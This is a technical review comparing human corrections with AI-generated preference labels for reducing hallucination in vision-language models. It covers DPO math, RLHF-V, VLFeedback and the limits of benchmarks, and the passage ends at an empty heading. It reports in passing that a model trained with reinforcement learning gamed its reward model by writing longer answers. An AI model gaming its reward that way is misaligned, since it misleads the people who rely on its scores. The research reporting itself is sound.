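# The cost and data efficiency of human corrections and AI feedback for reducing vision-language hallucination

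## Hallucination in vision-language models and how training reduces it

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and answers in text. Its answers often include statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) found invented objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of the short captions that systems of the time produced. Longer answers leave more room for error. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them.

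Further training removes much of this hallucination. The training data are mainly either a small set of responses, from about a thousand to a few thousand, whose errors people have corrected, or tens of thousands of comparisons labeled by another model. Human correction is slow and expensive, but the cheap labeler model also hallucinates. The choice between them depends on whether the small human sets still match or beat the AI labels when both have the same number of examples, and when both have the same budget.

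Suppose a photograph shows a dog lying to the left of a couch, with two books on the couch and a bare wall behind it. A model writes, "A dog lies to the right of a couch. Three books are on the couch, and a clock hangs above it." The clock is an object error, "three" is a count error, and "right" is a position error. The rest is true, which helps make such answers easy to believe.

Vision-language models hallucinate partly because they learn which things tend to appear together. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioning systems that hallucinated more tended to make mistakes that a text-only language model would also make, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. Ordinary fine-tuning does not address this directly, because it trains a model to imitate reference answers without showing it which statements are false. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) add in *Aligning Large Multimodal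 Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that imitation can teach a model to guess, because the people or models writing the reference answers do not know what that model can make out in the image.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair supplies the missing negative example by including two responses to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. For the dog photograph, the rejected response could be the description above, and the preferred response could be a corrected version: "A dog lies to the left of a couch. Two books are on the couch."

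Most of the methods at issue learn from such pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text-only language models. The older route first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to make the target model (the one that should hallucinate less) score well on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to that problem has an exact form, and that one can turn it around: the reward of a response equals a constant times the log of how much likelier the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs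 no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the input, here the image and the prompt together.
- $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
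- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the target model from before this training.
- $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a response: how far its log-probability has moved from the reference model's.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss holds the target model to the reference.
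- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose the reference model gives the corrected dog description a log-probability of −42 and the faulty one −40, which makes the faulty one about seven times as likely. At the first step the target model is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some training the target model gives −39 and −44. The log-ratios are now +3 and −4, a difference of 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7)$, or 0.403. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Yu and colleagues used, it is $-\log\sigma(3.5)$, or 0.030. At that point the pair has almost stopped changing the weights, which is how a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference.

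The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making the corrected description less likely. If the two log-probabilities had gone to −45 and −50, for example, the log-ratios would be −3 and −10, so the difference would again be 7 and the loss would be the same. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, saw preferred responses lose probability in this way, found that it hurt results, and added a term to the loss to prevent it.

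### What the benchmarks count

Rohrbach and colleagues also devised CHAIR, the oldest of the measures still in wide use. It compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects that human annotators marked or described in the image, and it yields two rates:

$$\text{mention-level rate} = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{response-level rate} = \frac{\text{responses with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all responses}}$$

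The dog description mentions four objects, one of them false, so its mention-level rate is 25%, and at the response level it counts as hallucinated. Neither number reflects the wrong count or the wrong position. An invented lamp wouldn't register either, because CHAIR checks only the 80 object types in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and these don't include lamps. When annotators corrected model responses for Yu and colleagues, only 41.2% of the corrections concerned objects, which suggests that CHAIR misses a large share of errors. Word matching also produces false positives. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had to filter out "orange" because CHAIR kept flagging it as a fruit when captions used the word for the color.

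Object HalBench applies the same two rates to long, detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues' version uses 300 COCO images and eight differently worded prompts, and it identifies objects with ChatGPT instead of a word list. It still covers only COCO objects. Scores for the same model also differ between papers, so comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons across papers. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies start from, Yu and colleagues report a response-level rate of 46.3% and a mention-level rate of 22.6%. Yang and colleagues, who say they used the same code, report 51.0% and 13.7%.

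A model can lower both rates by saying less. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 1,004 images and 337 annotated object types, therefore also reports coverage, the share of an image's annotated objects that a response mentions. If annotators listed six objects in the dog photograph, the description above, which gets three of them right, would have a coverage of 50%. Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths and found that coverage and hallucination both rise as responses get longer. Training can reduce coverage along with hallucination. The method of Yang and colleagues lowered the share of AMBER responses with hallucinated objects from 34.7% to 11.6% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5, but coverage also fell, from 51.6% to 47.9%. Most of that reduction in hallucination is real, though some of it comes from the model being more cautious.

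AMBER also has yes-or-no questions about attributes and relations, but in open descriptions it checks only objects. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER computes a rate for each response and then takes the mean, while CHAIR pools all mentions across responses. If one response has one false object out of two and another has none out of ten, the rate is 25% under AMBER and 8.3% under CHAIR.

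MMHal-Bench is designed to catch more kinds of error. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and questions about absent objects, and chose them so that an early LLaVA model would hallucinate. GPT-4 grades the answers from zero to six, and a grade below three counts as a hallucination. It is given a list of the object categories in the image and a human-written answer, but not the image itself. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases for two models, but also concede that short or evasive answers can score well. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from such incomplete information, so they had people judge the answers instead.

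They also built MHumanEval, in which people do all the judging. It has 146 samples, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, and annotators mark each hallucinated segment and its type. It is the only one of these measures that would catch all three errors in the dog description. Because the sample is small, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points between two models is weak evidence that one is better. The response-level rate also counts an answer with one error the same as an answer with ten, which can distort comparisons between models. Three quarters of GPT-4V's errors were in fewer than half of its hallucinated responses, while the errors of the model that Yu and colleagues trained were spread more evenly.

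Automatic scores broadly agree with human judgments, but they can change a lot with the wording of the prompt. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, tested several benchmarks on 20 versions of nine open models. AMBER's description scores correlated with human judgments at 0.88 and MMHal-Bench's at 0.75, which is good enough to tell a large difference from none. But when "Describe the image." became "Provide a description of the image.", one model's average AMBER response shrank from 105 words to 10, and its mention-level rate fell by three quarters, from 15.1% to 3.7%, without any training. AMBER's scores under the two wordings correlated at only 0.53.

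A hallucination rate is therefore weak evidence without a coverage or length figure beside it, and some recent papers now report these figures. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports caption length and a score that includes object recall alongside CHAIR, and *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) gives average word counts for its AMBER captions. But *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no single measure of faithfulness has become standard, so papers still report results using different measures.

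### Percentage points and relative falls

Papers report reductions in hallucination rates either in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. A fall from 40% to 30% is 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms, while a fall from 8% to 4% is only 4 points but 50% in relative terms. The change in points shows how many answers in a hundred will improve. Relative reductions make it easier to compare models with different starting rates, but they also look more impressive in an abstract. The 34.8% reduction reported by Yu and colleagues is relative. The share of MHumanEval responses with object errors fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, a difference of 11.7 points, or 17 of 146 responses.

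### Who labels, in what form, and whose responses

Human corrections and AI feedback are hard to compare by number of examples alone, because the datasets differ in more than size and labeler, and studies often change several things at once. Yu and colleagues used 1,400 human-corrected responses, while RLAIF-V has 16,000 AI-labeled examples in the version Yang and colleagues tested, and VLFeedback has 80,000 labeled by GPT-4V.

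The labeler is the person or labeler model that judges the responses. When a model does this, the result is called AI feedback. The form of the label is a separate choice. A ranking label records only which of two whole responses is better. In a segment correction, the labeler rewrites only the wrong words, and the original and corrected texts form the preference pair. In claim checking, a labeler model splits each response into single factual claims and judges each claim against the image. The response with fewer false claims becomes the preferred one. The responses can come from the target model itself, which makes them on-policy data, or from another model or a human writer.

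| Training set | Labeler | Form of label | Source of responses | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | people | ranking | target model | 10,000 |
| Yu and colleagues (RLHF-V) | people | segment correction | target model, then corrected by people | 1,400 |
| RLAIF-V | open labeler model | claim checking | target model | 16,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4V | sentence correction | target model, then corrected by GPT-4V | 4,800 |

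RLAIF-V and RLHF-V differ in the labeler, the form of the label, and the source of the preferred text, so a difference in their results may not be due to the labeler. Even a careful comparison can have this kind of problem. To show the value of corrections over rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their own data with 2,200 of the human rankings that Sun and colleagues had collected. People labeled both sets, but the corrections applied to text from the model that Yu and colleagues were training, while the rankings applied to text from a different model.

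The source of the responses can matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write, because the penalty for drifting from the reference grows without limit as that response's probability approaches zero. Strictly, this argument applies only to responses with zero probability, which a language model never quite assigns, so the support for their claim comes from their experiment. They used the same 4,800 examples with GPT-4V's corrections to train models with and without ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which made those responses likely before DPO began. Fine-tuning first reduced the share of AMBER responses containing a hallucinated object from 22.6% to 11.6% for the smaller model and from 27.5% to 12.8% for the larger one.

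So the rate halved with the same labeler and labels, a change large enough to hide a moderate difference between human and AI labels. Some of the drop may come from the extra training on good answers, since fine-tuning alone, without DPO, cut the smaller model's rate from 34.7% to 23.2%.

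## Human corrections of wrong segments

The main evidence that small human datasets can reduce hallucination comes from RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues' method of training on human corrections of wrong segments. Their model, trained on 1,400 corrected responses, hallucinated in 55.5% of its MHumanEval answers, compared with 72.6% for Sun and colleagues' model, which was trained on 10,000 human rankings. The two models differ in much more than their labels, so the gap alone is weak evidence for the effect of the corrections.

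### From a faulty response to a preference pair

Yu and colleagues started with 1,400 prompts about images. Some came from an existing instruction-tuning dataset, and GPT-4 generated others that ask for a detailed description, such as "Explain the image's various components in depth." Muffin, an open vision-language model built around a 13-billion-parameter language model, generated the responses. Annotators compared each response with its image and rewrote the segments that the image did not support.

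Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clock tower. One response describes a clock face on every side of the tower, a time of 11:50, and orange and pink flags. In the corrected version, the clock face is on the front, the time is 15:26, and the flags are red, green, yellow and blue. Another response gives the time as 11:20, places the flags in the wrong corner and mentions several people scattered around the scene. The annotator corrected the time and the corner and replaced the invented people with trees behind the buildings, so the corrected text is about as informative as the original.

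The original and corrected responses then form a preference pair without further work. The corrected responses average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, or about one correction every 24 words. Of the roughly 3,700 corrections, 41.2% concern objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions. The rest are miscellaneous errors.

The public dataset is larger than the one behind the original result. On the code page for *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023), the team announced 1,065 more examples in December 2023, based on responses from LLaVA-13B. In January 2024 it released a set of about 5,700 corrections, which covers responses from Qwen-VL-Chat, InstructBLIP and other models, and adds paintings, landmarks and images of text to the everyday scenes. Later papers tend to use this version. *Preference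 Packing* (2026) describes RLHF-V as a set of 5,700 pairs, and *NOBODY Was There* (2026) found 5,415 usable pairs in it. A later result "with RLHF-V data" may therefore rest on four times as many corrections as the original result, many of them made to responses from models other than Muffin.

### Why a correction should teach more than a ranking

Yu and colleagues' argument for corrections starts from the difference between the two responses in a pair, which they split into three parts:

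$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

- $Y$ is the whole difference between the preferred and the rejected response.
- $Y_p$ is the true preference, meaning whatever makes one response really better, such as the right time on the clock.
- $Y_s$ is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to go with preferred responses in the data but have nothing to do with why people preferred them.
- $Y_n$ is noise, meaning different ways of saying the same thing.

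The two clock tower responses differ in all three ways. They make different factual errors, and training should act on that difference. Only one includes the claim that the flags add "a festive touch". If preferred responses often contained such phrases, the model could learn to write them instead of learning to look at the flags. The image also "features" a clock tower in one response and "shows" one in the other. This difference is noise, which doesn't push the model in a wrong direction but does increase the number of examples it needs.

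Ranking these two responses would combine all of their differences into a single judgment. It would also be hard, since each response gets some things right that the other gets wrong. Neither ranking would teach the model that the time is 15:26, because neither response says so. A correction solves all three problems because it changes only the wrong segments and puts the right answer in the preferred text.

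Yu and colleagues say that corrections exclude shallow bias and noise altogether, which is probably a little too strong, because annotators have habits. If they tend to replace specific claims with vaguer ones, for example, that tendency will appear throughout the dataset, and a model can learn it as easily as it learns the facts.

Sun and colleagues took 10,000 conversations about images and had their own fine-tuned model write new versions of the last response in each, with some randomness in word choice. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then chose the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if there was a tie.

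One of the worked examples for the crowdworkers shows a crowded street. One response mentions an Apple store and parked vehicles, and the other mentions a man holding an umbrella, but none of these are in the image. The expected answer, that the umbrella response has fewer hallucinations, is correct, but it puts a false statement into the training data as part of a preferred response. In another example, about a sleeping cat, the printed label favors one response, while the explanation says that this response hallucinates and the other is factual. This may only be a slip in the paper, but such a slip is much easier to make with a ranking label than when writing out a correction.

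Sun and colleagues trained on these rankings through a reward model and reinforcement learning. They encountered a problem similar to the shallow bias that Yu and colleagues describe. The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and the target model learned to raise its score by writing longer responses. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the reward model human-written captions of the image and adding a length penalty. The share of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench still did not fall. It went from 67% to 68% for the smaller model and from 55% to 57% for the larger one, although the average grade improved for both. These changes amount to only one or two of the benchmark's 96 answers, but the results show no sign that the rankings reduced hallucination.

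This comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking labels, because the training method also differs from DPO. Yu and colleagues' own comparison comes closer. In it, 200 corrections did about as well as 2,200 of the rankings, though the rankings were of another model's responses.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on text-only models. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), they built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each:

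- In the revision set, the target model wrote a response and GPT-4-turbo made small changes to improve it.
- In the on-policy ranking set, the target model wrote two responses and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.
- In the off-policy ranking set, other models wrote both responses and the dataset already contained the judgments.
- In the control set, the target model wrote the rejected response and GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred one from scratch.

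The control matters because GPT-4-turbo is a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, so its revisions might help just by exposing the smaller model to better writing. But the revision set gave the best results of the four, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that this was mainly because the two texts in each pair matched closely. Their best model, which also used a modified loss, gained 7.65 percentage points on a benchmark of general ability.

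This supports Yu and colleagues' argument, but the experiment measured general ability rather than hallucination, and the revisions aimed at clarity and engagement as well as correctness. A model made the revisions, so if the form of the label is what helps, a labeler model with good enough vision should be able to provide much of the same benefit, and the human annotator matters mainly for accuracy.

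*DCRM* (2025) quantifies the same idea with a score for preference pairs. The score is high when a reward model gives the two responses very different ratings, but the texts are similar in wording and in probability under the reference model. A good correction meets both conditions. Two unrelated descriptions may also differ greatly in quality, but they differ in many irrelevant ways too.

Near-identical pairs may also increase the risk that DPO makes the preferred response less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which pairs that differed by only a few words had this effect. In its own experiments, the similarity of the two responses in the model's internal representations predicted the problem better than the number of changed words, which did not predict it in general. Corrected pairs could well be similar in this way, but Yu and colleagues do not report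 whether their preferred responses became less likely during training.

### Marking errors without correcting them

Annotators can also mark the wrong segments without correcting them. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) did this on a larger scale with a dataset called M-HalDetect. The open model InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images, 16,000 in total. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% on a training course, divided the descriptions into segments and labeled each one as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, which covers subjective remarks such as a comment on the lively atmosphere of a street. A fourth label, unsure, was a last resort.

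Because nobody rewrote anything, there are no preference pairs, and ordinary DPO doesn't apply. Gunjal and colleagues changed the loss so that it works on single segments. For a segment $y$ that follows the input and earlier text $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \begin{cases} \;\;\,r & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -r & \text{if the segment is inaccurate} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

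Here $r$ is the log-ratio of the segment, so training makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely than they were under the reference model. The best version ignores analysis segments. Results got worse when Gunjal and colleagues treated these as errors too, and their explanation is plausible. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective sentence, and if training discourages that sentence, the model keeps writing after it has run out of accurate details.

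In a human evaluation on 50 new images, the inaccurate share of the descriptive text fell from 29% to 17%, which is the 41% relative reduction in the paper's abstract. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the descriptions had become slightly more generic, so some of the improvement may have come from including less detail.

Yu and colleagues object that this kind of label is incomplete, because it doesn't include what the model should have written. If an annotator marks "right" as wrong in "a dog lies to the right of a couch", training lowers the probability of "right", but the freed probability can go to "front" or "back" as easily as to "left". A correction supplies the right word, so training can raise the probability of that word. The objection makes sense, but neither paper tests it. Testing it would require comparing marked and corrected versions of the same responses with the same target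 model. The 41% and Yu and colleagues' 34.8% can't replace that comparison, because the first is a share of words and the second a share of responses, and the two studies began with different models.

Researchers still collect marked segments, now often to test systems that detect hallucinations. One recent dataset, SHEEP, has 20,000 items in four languages and was used for a 2026 competition in detecting hallucinated segments. The competition had 27 teams (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), an entry in the competition, reports that 74.7% of the English training responses contain at least one marked segment. Of the labels, 44.1% are for incorrect descriptions of something visible and 40.4% are for inventions.

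SHEEP is also relevant to the claim that annotators find correcting segments clearer than ranking whole responses. For every character, the dataset records whether one, two or three annotators marked it as part of a hallucination. The competition also scored systems on how well they predicted this agreement, and *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a system that prompts the model to estimate it for every segment it marks. So people can disagree about whether something is an error and about where it begins and ends. Yu and colleagues say that corrections greatly improved annotation quality, but they don't report how often annotators agreed. Still, two people would probably agree more on the time shown by a clock than on which of two flawed descriptions is better.

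### Extra weight for the corrected words

Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so a corrected word counts no more than any other. Yu and colleagues wanted the corrected words to count for more, because these carry the human judgment. Their version, dense DPO, keeps the DPO loss but scores each response with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|$$

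- $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response (a word or part of a word), and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it.
- $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, and $|y_u|$ is how many there are.
- $y_c$ is the set of tokens in corrected segments. In the rejected response, these are the wrong tokens that the annotator replaced.
- $\gamma$ is the extra weight for those tokens, which Yu and colleagues set to 5.
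- $N$ is the total weight. Dividing by it keeps the length of a response from affecting its score.

For example, suppose the rejected sentence is "The dog lies right of the couch" and the corrected one is "The dog lies left of the couch". If each word counts as one token, each sentence has six unchanged words and one corrected word, so $N = 6 + 5 \times 1 = 11$. The corrected word has 5/11 (45%) of the weight, compared with 1/7 (14%) in plain DPO.

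Suppose some training has raised the log-probability of "left" by 0.6 and lowered that of "right" by 1.0. Suppose it has also raised the total log-probability of "of the couch" by 0.2 after "left" and lowered it by 0.2 after "right". The words "The dog lies" come before the correction, so they have the same probability in both sentences and cancel out.

In plain DPO, the log-ratios are $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$ and $-1.0 - 0.2 = -1.2$, a difference of 2.0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.313. In dense DPO, they are

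$$\frac{5 \times 0.6 + 0.2}{11} = 0.291 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5 \times (-1.0) - 0.2}{11} = -0.473$$

The difference is 0.764, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.382)$, or 0.520. The corrected word accounts for 95% of the difference, up from 80%, so changes to words that were already correct have less effect on the loss.

Dividing by $N$ also makes the loss higher than in plain DPO. A $\beta$ of 0.5 therefore lets the model move further from the reference than it would in plain DPO, and the effect grows with response length. If eight words in a 64-word response belong to corrected segments, $N$ is 96.

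The weighting made little difference. On MHumanEval, 55.5% of responses contained a hallucination with dense DPO and 57.5% with plain DPO, a gap of three responses out of 146. Object errors were equally common under both losses, while dense DPO had fewer position errors (7.5% against 11.6%) and more number errors (14.4% against 11.6%). Yu and colleagues take this as evidence for the dense loss, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Most of whatever the corrections contribute seems to remain with plain DPO, so it is reasonable to compare them with other labels under that simpler loss.

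### What the headline figure means

The 34.8% reduction covers only object errors on MHumanEval, and other measures in the same paper differ considerably. The share of MHumanEval responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with object hallucinations fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, a relative reduction of 76%. The MHumanEval rate for any hallucination is the closest to what a user would notice, and by that measure more than half of the responses still contained an error.

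On Object HalBench, the model did slightly better than GPT-4V, which scored 13.6%. But GPT-4V's responses mentioned 2.1 times as many objects, which gave it about twice as many chances to get one wrong. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated was nearly the same, at 7.5% for the model and 7.3% for GPT-4V.

Yu and colleagues do not report coverage, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from less detailed answers. They argue that the model stayed as helpful as before, but their other scores are mixed. GPT-4's grades for informativeness on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0. On LLaVA Bench, a general test that GPT-4 also grades, the score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. These scores are consistent with a small loss of detail.

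Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, almost as many as the corrections. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but its all-type rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's original rate. Its object error rate rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. Yu and colleagues conclude that training a model on text beyond its abilities teaches it to make things up. Corrections mostly avoid this problem because they change only a few segments of the model's own text. But if the model can't make out the hands of a clock, a corrected time may still teach it to guess.

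Yu and colleagues also tested whether the corrections made the model less likely to hallucinate objects that usually appear in a scene. They chose four types of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and compared how often each model hallucinated the ten most common objects there with how often it hallucinated the same objects across all images. The rate in the matching scene was on average 9.2 percentage points higher for LLaVA-1.5, 5.0 points higher for GPT-4V, and 1.7 points higher for the corrected model.

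They read this as a sign that corrections teach a model where plausible guesses stop being justified. But the corrected model also started from far lower rates, which left less room for an increase. The relative increase, averaged over the four scenes, was about 43% for both LLaVA-1.5 and the corrected model. It seems more likely that the corrected model invents fewer of these objects everywhere than that it has lost the tendency to invent more of them in these scenes. The test did not include Muffin itself, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison.

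### How much the corrections did

Before training Muffin on the corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a large public collection of questions about images with short human answers, because they suspected the machine-written text in its earlier training had made it hallucinate. They also stopped cropping images during training, since a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. Restoring cropping raised the all-type rate from 55.5% to 59.6%, or by six responses, while object errors became slightly rarer.

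VQAv2 had a larger effect:

| Share of responses with an error | Muffin | After VQAv2 | After VQAv2 and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHumanEval, objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| MHumanEval, positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| MHumanEval, numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| MHumanEval, all types | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, judged by people | 68.8% | 58.3% | 52.1% |

On MHumanEval, the number of responses with any type of hallucination fell from 109 to 95 after the VQAv2 step and to 81 after the human corrections, so the corrections account for half of the total improvement. With only 146 samples, the drop from 95 to 81 could partly be luck.

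The effects of the two steps are easier to separate by type of error. Training on VQAv2 didn't reduce object or position errors, but it accounts for most of the fall in number errors, perhaps because many of its questions are about counting. The corrections reduced the responses with object errors from 50 to 32 and those with position errors from 25 to 11, drops that are harder to attribute to chance. So the headline 34.8% reduction came from the corrections, or at least from the step in which the model learned from them. The larger fall on Object HalBench probably did too, since that benchmark counts only object errors, but Yu and colleagues don't give a score there for the model trained on VQAv2 alone.

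They also don't report results for the corrections without the earlier fine-tuning on VQAv2. That fine-tuning may have made the corrections more effective, or removed errors that the corrections would have removed anyway.

The figure of 1,400 examples leaves out VQAv2, whose test portion alone contains 107,000 pairs of images and questions, so the finished model learned from far more than 1,400 human labels. The figure of 10,000 rankings also leaves out other human-labeled data. Before collecting the rankings, Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned their model on 122,000 examples from VQAv2 and two other human-labeled datasets, and their reinforcement learning used another 72,000 prompts, many of them with human-written captions. Comparing 1,400 with 10,000 therefore covers only the new labels each team had to collect. That is the right count for someone who can download the public datasets for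 free, but it understates how much human labeling it takes to train such a model.

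## Preference labels from GPT-4V and from open models

A labeler model can replace the human annotator only if it detects the target model's errors. It may miss them, since GPT-4V hallucinated in nearly half of its answers on MHumanEval, and the open models of its time did worse. But checking a statement can be easier than writing a true one, so a model that hallucinates may still be a useful labeler. How useful it is depends largely on how much it has to check at once.

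### Whole responses rated by GPT-4V

Li, Xie and colleagues released the largest of the early AI-labeled datasets, *VLFeedback* (2024), after a first version in 2023. It has 82,400 instructions about 67,000 images. About half of the instructions come from two existing collections of questions and description requests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote from text descriptions of the images. The rest include instructions about documents and medical images, misleading questions, and attempts to get unsafe answers. For each instruction, Li and colleagues drew at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and had each write a response. The pool included several versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL-Chat, and GPT-4V.

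GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four responses in a single query. It rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the text fits the image) and ethical considerations, and gave a reason for each rating. Li and colleagues averaged each response's three ratings, paired the responses to each instruction, and marked the one with the higher average in each pair as preferred. They dropped ties. Four responses make six pairs, so 82,400 instructions could give about 494,000 pairs. The final set has 399,400 pairs, which suggests that about a fifth of the comparisons ended in a tie.

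Faithfulness makes up only a third of the score because the three ratings are averaged. Suppose a short, accurate answer gets 5 for faithfulness, 3 for helpfulness and 5 for ethics, an average of 4.33. A fuller answer with one invented detail might get 4, 5 and 5, an average of 4.67. The second answer is then preferred, and DPO makes the invented detail more likely. The faithfulness ratings also have almost the same distribution as the helpfulness ratings, and Li and colleagues suspect that an answer that seems helpful gets more credit for accuracy.

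Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V's preferences match people's by having volunteers compare the responses in 200 random pairs. The volunteers agreed with GPT-4V in 76% of cases, as often as they agreed with each other. On 200 more pairs from the unsafe requests, volunteers agreed with GPT-4V in 71% of cases and with each other in 69%. Even with a margin of error of about six percentage points on each figure, GPT-4V comes close to a human rater at this task.

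However, the task was to pick the response with the better overall quality. Two raters who both like the more detailed answer will agree even if neither has checked the details against the image. The 76% is therefore weak evidence about how often GPT-4V notices a hallucination.

Li and colleagues describe two cases in which every annotator disagreed with GPT-4V. In one, the question is whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One response correctly says the clock is on the right side of the image, and the other says there is no such clock. GPT-4V gave the correct response 1 for faithfulness and the incorrect one 5. It also gave both full marks for helpfulness, although they contradict each other.

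The other case shows the bias toward long answers that Li and colleagues list among the limitations of their dataset. Asked for the main objects in a photograph of a barn, one model named a cow and a calf in one sentence. Another wrote a rambling paragraph that mentioned ear tags, cattle behind the windows and how dull the scene was. GPT-4V marked the calf as an error and gave the short answer 1 for faithfulness and 1 for helpfulness. It also flagged an error in the long answer but gave it 3 and 4. The annotators preferred the short answer and considered the ear tags a hallucination.

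GPT-4V may also favor its own writing. It gave its own responses an average of 4.60 for faithfulness and no other model more than 3.58. GPT-4V was the best model in the pool, so much of this lead must be real, but Li and colleagues concede that some of it may come from a preference for its own detailed style. The low score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 is harder to explain. Its overall average was 3.06, far below the 7-billion-parameter version's 3.95, although the larger model usually does slightly better on benchmarks. Something may have gone wrong when it generated its responses.

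Still, the ratings reflect more than a preference for length or for GPT-4V's style. Li and colleagues trained two comparison models without the ratings, marking the longest response as preferred for one and GPT-4V's response as preferred for the other. On the perception part of MME, a broad test of visual skills, these models scored 1,334 and 1,210, both below the 1,439 of Qwen-VL-Chat, the model they started from. Silkie, which was trained on the actual ratings, scored 1,540.

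Silkie's average grade on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.89 to 3.02 on a scale from zero to six. Over 96 questions, this is about the same as two answers going from the worst grade to the best. The answers also grew from 22 to 27 words on average, which would normally add errors, so the grade may slightly understate the improvement. Two newer LLaVA models gained more from the same data, about 0.3 each. The dataset makes models better in general, but its effect on Silkie's hallucination is small for nearly 400,000 pairs.

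### Single claims checked by an open model

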